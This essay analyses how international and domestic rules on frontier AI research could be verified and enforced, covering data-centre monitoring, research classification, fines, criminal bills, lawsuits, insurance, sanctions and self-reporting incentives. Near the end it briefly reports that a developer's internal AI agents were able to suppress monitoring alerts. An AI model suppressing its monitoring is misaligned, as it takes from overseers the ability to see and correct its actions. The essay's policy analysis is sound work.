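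In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year, so a 3% increase would delay buyers by roughly a month. He accepts that bans can lead to wider police powers, as laws against cocaine did, but compares registering and inspecting chips to the controls on certain medicines. The comparison is fair for large data centres, which few people own. It would become less reassuring if better methods forced governments to register ordinary computers.

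MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how monitoring inside a data centre could work when neither side trusts the other:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic between machines.
2. A small, simple computer that both sides trust makes a digital fingerprint of the records, so the owner can't change them later.
3. Inspectors pick some of the records at random.
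4. Machines with no outside connection rerun or examine those samples and report whether they match what the owner declared.

Random sampling keeps the cost down because inspectors need to examine only a small share of a data centre's jobs. If 1% of the jobs broke the rules, 300 random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% did, the chance would be 26%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 samples to reach 95%. These figures hold only if the records are complete and inspectors recognise a forbidden job when they see one.

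Much of this equipment still has to be built and tested. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes from deliberately pessimistic assumptions that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls on chips that could withstand a capable government. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing such measures. This makes sense because each side would have to trust the equipment.

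### An experiment that helps both safety and capability

Checks can show what a laboratory is doing, but somebody still has to decide whether that work is allowed. This is difficult when the same method makes AI both safer and more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

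Suppose a declared laboratory finds a way to train models to notice and correct their own mistakes. In small tests, the models mislead people less often but also complete longer programming tasks. The laboratory wants to try the method in a run of 5 × 10²² operations, which falls in the middle band of MIRI's draft.

The Research Controls division would classify the experiment. The draft's definition depends on whether a method would "significantly increase model capabilities", so the laboratory's good intentions wouldn't decide the classification. The draft gives no figure for "significantly", so the division could call the work unrestricted, control it or ban it, and experts could defend any of the three.

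The division's evidence would be the plan, the code and the small tests. These could mislead it in either direction, because results in small models are a poor guide to results in large ones. The proposed run would provide much better evidence, but the division would have to decide before it took place.

The approved list is another obstacle, because a run of this size may use only listed techniques, and a new method won't be listed. The technical body could add the method or make an exception, but either the United States or China could veto that. If each government wrongly objected to a good experiment with probability 0.16, as in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, at least one of them would block it 29% of the time. Either might also object because the laboratory belonged to its rival.

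If the division said no, the laboratory could ask it to clarify or move the boundary. The laboratory would have to appeal to the same body because the draft's articles on research provide no independent panel. The draft has a process for disputes between governments, but a laboratory could use it only if its own government took up the case.

A better procedure would send doubtful cases to a separate panel that must decide by a deadline and give reasons. The panel could approve an experiment in stages. For example, the laboratory might first train a model with 10²² operations, measure its honesty and general ability, and stop if ability rose by more than an agreed amount. A panel of five independent reviewers deciding by majority vote would block far fewer good experiments than two governments with a veto each. But governments that see a threat to their survival may refuse to be outvoted,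 which is probably why the draft gives each of them a veto.

Plan A has a similar gap. In its scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that keeps learning on the job from little data, and the governments disagree about whether to allow it. The LessWrong post *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a dispute. A defender of the plan replied in the comments that governments could handle cases one by one, which would still be much better than the present situation. The critic answered that leaders would hesitate to make their economies so vulnerable to a rival without knowing how the deal would resolve disagreements. The critic has the stronger argument, since the disputed cases are likely to be the most valuable ones.

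### Secrets, judgement and ordinary science

Companies would worry that a rival's inspectors could learn their methods. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors couldn't take data or storage devices out of the building, and the system would log who looked at what, but inspectors could still remember what they had read. The ban on new methods would reduce the damage by leaving fewer new secrets to steal. Still, a company that wanted to keep using a secret technique in its larger runs would presumably have to describe it to get it onto the approved list. Automated review could protect much of the other secret information if both sides trusted the software. Military data centres would be the hardest case, and the draft allows them less intrusive checks, which other countries might see as a loophole.

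Even with better instruments, people have to decide whether a gap in the records is a clerical error or a hidden experiment, and whether to report a finding that would embarrass their own government. The AI Futures Project's account of how Plan A could fail includes regulators who defer too much to companies and officials who underestimate a risk because they want to succeed. Written rules about which findings inspectors must report, and to whom, would leave less room for such failures. Inspectors from rival countries would also help, because each has a reason to question problems the other wants to overlook.

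The harm to legitimate science is harder to reduce. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and hope to do little damage outside AI, though they accept that the rules may have to be fairly broad within AI. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once the work became illegal. The treaty is meant to cause that drop, but researchers in neighbouring fields might also give up permitted work because they weren't sure it was allowed.

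Academics could face the most legal risk. Under MIRI's draft, a university group with a dozen chips would need no approval for a small training run, but the ban on certain research would apply to it at any scale. A student who found a much cheaper way to train a general model might break the law without meaning to, and would have no company lawyers to ask beforehand. The draft provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries, and researchers could ask the division which research is banned. The group would need an answer within days, and a promise that nobody would punish it for asking.

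## Penalties and incentives

Inspections deter a laboratory only if it faces consequences when inspectors find a breach. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described when a self-interested actor will obey a rule. If the actor keeps its gain even when caught, it will obey when p × F is greater than G, where p is the chance that a breach is detected and punished, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

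Suppose a company could gain $50 million by skipping a required safety assessment, and regulators would catch it half the time. The penalty would have to be more than $100 million to make skipping the assessment unprofitable on average. If the regulators also took back the gain, any penalty above $50 million would be enough.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. For example, sending police to the places with the most crime reduces it, while lengthening sentences that are already long does little. In this formula, by contrast, a likely small penalty deters as well as an unlikely large one. Most of Nagin's evidence concerns street crime, and a company with lawyers and accountants probably calculates more carefully than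 a burglar. Still, the evidence counts against any rule that relies on a severe penalty to make up for weak inspections.

Becker's condition assumes self-interest, whereas the actors in Bostrom and colleagues' model believe that their project will do good. A penalty could still help them. In the example of five companies, each should have started the experiment only if it estimated the value at above 0.83, instead of above zero. A guaranteed penalty of 0.83 on the same scale would move each company to that threshold without discussion or a vote. However, it would work only if the companies cared as much about the penalty to themselves as about everyone else's welfare.

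### Conditions on public money

Research funders can punish a breach by cutting off funding, without going to court. The American government has used this power over gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily.

In October 2014, after the dispute over the H5N1 papers and several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects and later made exceptions for ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began sending such proposals to a review panel before paying for them. By 2019 the department had cleared both groups behind the H5N1 papers to resume. One group was in the Netherlands, and US officials had power over its laboratory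 because the US funded its work.

The government wrote a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect a year later. The day before it did, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they did. The White House missed the deadline, so the suspension lasted longer than planned. Under the order, a researcher who breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Officials may also hold the researcher's university responsible, which gives universities a strong reason to watch their staff.

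Funding penalties don't bind people who don't need the money. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the Omicron variant's spike protein with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus, and the hybrid killed eight of the ten mice they infected. An NIH official complained that the agency hadn't heard about the work beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to disclose them. Trump's order called for a strategy, and if necessary a new law, to cover research without federal funding. The NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA didn't cover such research in the 1970s either, and rules tied to federal funding would also miss most frontier AI research.

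### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to protect them from HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting edited embryos but set no criminal penalty.

He Jiankui kept the work private by taking unpaid leave from his university in Shenzhen and raising his own funds. Investigators later found that his team had used a forged ethics certificate. They also found that other people had taken blood tests in place of the prospective fathers, who had HIV, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. Some of the medical staff who handled the embryos didn't know they had been edited.

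Some scientists knew about He Jiankui's project before it became public. Michael Deem of Rice University, his former doctoral supervisor, met some of the volunteers. Several researchers at Stanford University had heard about the plans, and some had advised against them. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved, but he didn't make his objection public and remained an adviser until the news broke. Foreign scientists had no obvious authority to report to, and some believed that the project had ethical approval.

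Antonio Regalado, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, broke the story after finding the project in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The Associated Press published its own account within hours because He Jiankui had already given it the story. He had also recorded videos for the public and expected praise.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lesser sentences. His university had already dismissed him, and health officials banned him for life from reproductive medicine. China then changed its law. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned embryo can go to prison for up to three years in serious cases and up to seven in the worst.

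Nobody is known to have repeated He Jiankui's experiment. His prison sentence may have deterred others, but so may the almost universal condemnation from other scientists. He returned to gene-editing research after his release in 2022, so the professional sanctions were less lasting than they sounded.

He Jiankui wanted recognition, so he would have revealed that he had edited human embryos even if no journalist had found out. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a new training method for years without telling anyone. AI researchers also don't need a licence, so no professional body can punish them by revoking it.

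### Fines measured against revenue

Current laws on frontier developers mostly punish violations with fines. CNA noted in a September 2026 explainer that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Press reports in August put OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year, an unaudited figure that works out to about $1 million every 13 minutes.

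| Law | Fine | Compared with revenue of $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | 13 minutes, then 39 |
| Proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million for each day of violation | At least 0.9% of revenue while the violation lasts |
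| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days, or $1.2 billion |

Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes the daily fine in the proposed federal act as "real enforcement teeth". The fine would apply to companies that deploy a model without complying.

In the earlier example, the company gained $50 million by skipping an assessment. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if regulators caught it every time. The maximum European fine would deter it if the chance of paying was above about 4%. A court might count the same conduct as many violations of SB 53, but it would have to count more than fifty for the fines to exceed the gain. The Californian fine may still embarrass a company that cares about its reputation, and the state can bring larger claims under other laws.

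### Prison terms in the Sanders-Casar bill

A prison sentence punishes the person who made the decision, whereas a fine is paid by the company and ultimately its shareholders. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence, set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause work on advanced systems until the department had staff and rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is about 25 times the compute used for the most compute-intensive innovation in Barnett's catalogue, so the pause would not cover experiments the size of that innovation.

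Under a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from his office compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and describes a "corporate death penalty". According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with a violation.

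Forfeiture may be the most useful of these penalties, because the company would lose what it gained from the research. Nagin's evidence suggests that the length of prison terms would matter less than the department's power to monitor frontier systems throughout their development.

The bill's main weakness is its definition of the offence. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence, even if a company used the system only internally. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill on principle, but this objection is sound. Engineers can't avoid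 committing a crime if they don't know what it covers, and prosecutors might hesitate to charge people for work that every large developer does.

Both versions of the bill were still in committee in late 2026 and will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Casar has talked about a shorter bill that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better ones. Representative Ro Khanna planned a similar ban with criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). President Trump resists such rules and could veto any of these bills, so criminal penalties for capabilities research look unlikely before 2029.

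### Investigations under older laws

Officials have meanwhile turned to laws that don't mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency had begun an investigation earlier in the year. Its latest known step was to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI in October, which CBS News confirmed in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that it reportedly plans to question top executives.

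The FTC can more easily punish a company for misleading people about its safeguards than for running a dangerous experiment. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order telling the company how to behave, then seek fines if the company breaks the order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, for breaking a 2012 privacy order.

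California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

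If California wins, companies will know that they can be liable for how they test a model that nobody outside the company can use. But the case is only beginning, and a final judgment could take years. A company may train several more generations of models before then.

### Liability and insurance

Private lawsuits can also make risky research expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

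Under ordinary American negligence law, an injured person must show that the company was careless. Strict liability would make the company pay however careful it had been. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He also argues that no company could pay for a true catastrophe, so the prospect of a lawsuit deters too little. He therefore wants courts to award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

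Suppose an accident causes $10 million of damage, and one in every thousand such accidents would cause $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 billion per accident, and Weil would add roughly that amount in punitive damages. The reasoning is sound, but nobody knows the odds. The US Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and here they would be a thousand times the harm. Legislators would probably have to write a new rule.

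European countries must apply new product liability rules from 9 December 2026. People harmed by defective software, including AI, will be able to claim without proving negligence. The rules don't cover claims by companies, so they wouldn't have helped Hugging Face. They also apply only to products that a company has supplied.

If AI developers had to buy liability insurance, insurers would have a reason to inspect them and to charge more for dangerous work. American nuclear reactor operators, for example, must buy $500 million of private cover for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident elsewhere, so one operator's carelessness can cost the others money. The two layers total about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anything similar, and insurers may not want to offer such cover. In November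 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary company policies.

### Employees who can say no

A frontier developer's best researchers are hard to replace, so they can penalise the company sooner than a court can. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

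Employees don't always push towards caution. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had fired for not being candid with it. Many stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of shares.

By late 2026, some of the pressure was for restraint. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the bill's supporters. According to an Axios article reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this report in his November essay.

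Shares give employees a reason to stay quiet, and automation weakens them further, since a company then needs fewer people to agree with it.

### Sanctions and sabotage between states

No court can fine a powerful state that refuses to pay, so other governments have to rely on trade and threats. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Deliberately breaking these controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders-Casar bill. CNAS reported that large-scale smuggling continued anyway. This fits Nagin's finding, because the penalty was severe but the chance of being caught was low. Congress is now investigating how Nvidia's most advanced chips reached China, and members of both parties have demanded answers.

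Sanctions work best when the side imposing them controls something the other can't make. The United States and its allies control much of the chip industry, but each year of restrictions gives China more reason to build its own industry. Sanctions against a rich country therefore tend to slow a project but seldom stop it.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a harsher deterrent with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert interference, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think major powers are already in this position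 because large AI projects are easy to attack. They want governments to make the threat explicit so that nobody starts such a project by mistake.

Critics have raised several problems:

- A state must know when its rival is close to a decisive advance, and most of the signs are inside computers. It might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.
- Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Sabotage has to succeed beforehand, and a rival with hidden or scattered chips might survive it.
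- Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, so a rival may not believe the threat.

Hendrycks replies that states can deter each other without perfect information or exact red lines, as they did in the Cold War. This reply is reasonable for a project that needs several gigawatts of electricity, but much weaker for a covert project with 500,000 H100s, because spies might take years to find it.

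The record of sabotage and bombing against nuclear programmes is discouraging. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor in Iraq. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no determined weapons programme before the attack, though it was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, and that the attack led it to start such a programme in secret.

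### Rewards for keeping the rules

A government can also give compliant developers benefits and withdraw them if they break the rules. If a company would lose a benefit worth B, it will obey when p × (F + B) is greater than G. The threat of losing a $500 million contract would deter the company in the earlier example even if regulators could impose no fine and had only an 11% chance of catching a breach.

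Access to chips is probably the strongest reward, since every large project needs them. It also makes detection easier, because a company has to identify itself and its data centres to qualify. But more chips speed up the research that worries regulators. Government contracts avoid some of this problem, but they have less influence over a company that earns most of its money from other customers.

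Legal protection costs the government less. A law could shield a developer from some lawsuits if an independent assessor had approved its safeguards. This would serve the public poorly if the standard was weak or the company chose the assessor. Small companies might also struggle to qualify. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a related complaint in November about Amodei's proposed law, calling it "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that small developers can't. Exempting small models would address much of this complaint.

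The value of a reward that one state offers another depends on whether the promise will be kept. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its enrichment of uranium and received relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored the sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. Given this precedent, a government offered a reward for giving up an AI project would have reason to doubt that the reward would last.

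### When penalties encourage secrecy

Harsher penalties give people more reason to hide what they are doing. Suppose a regulator raises a fine from $100 million to $200 million, and companies respond by hiding their work well enough to cut the chance of detection from 50% to 20%. The expected penalty drops from $50 million to $40 million, and the regulator also knows less about their work.

This danger is already visible in AI. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents involving its models, although Scripps News noted that no industry-wide standard required it to. In October it reported that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and California's lawsuit cites that report as evidence against the company. Bonta is entitled to use the report, and he also accuses OpenAI of concealing the full extent of the problem. But another company's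 lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish less. The FTC's interest in METR could similarly discourage outside assessors from putting their findings in writing, even if the agency only wants information.

Aviation regulators treat an honest report differently from a cover-up. American pilots who accidentally break a rule have ten days to report it to a confidential system run by NASA. If the breach was not a crime and caused no accident, the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty. Antitrust prosecutors similarly offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess.

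An AI law could set a fine of $10 million for a breach that a developer reports within 15 days and $1 billion for one that it hides. A developer that thought the chance of discovery was above 1% would expect to save money by reporting. It should still have to give up what it gained from the breach, or it could profit by breaking the rules and then reporting itself. Regulators could make it delete the model or stop using the method, but its researchers would keep the knowledge they had gained.
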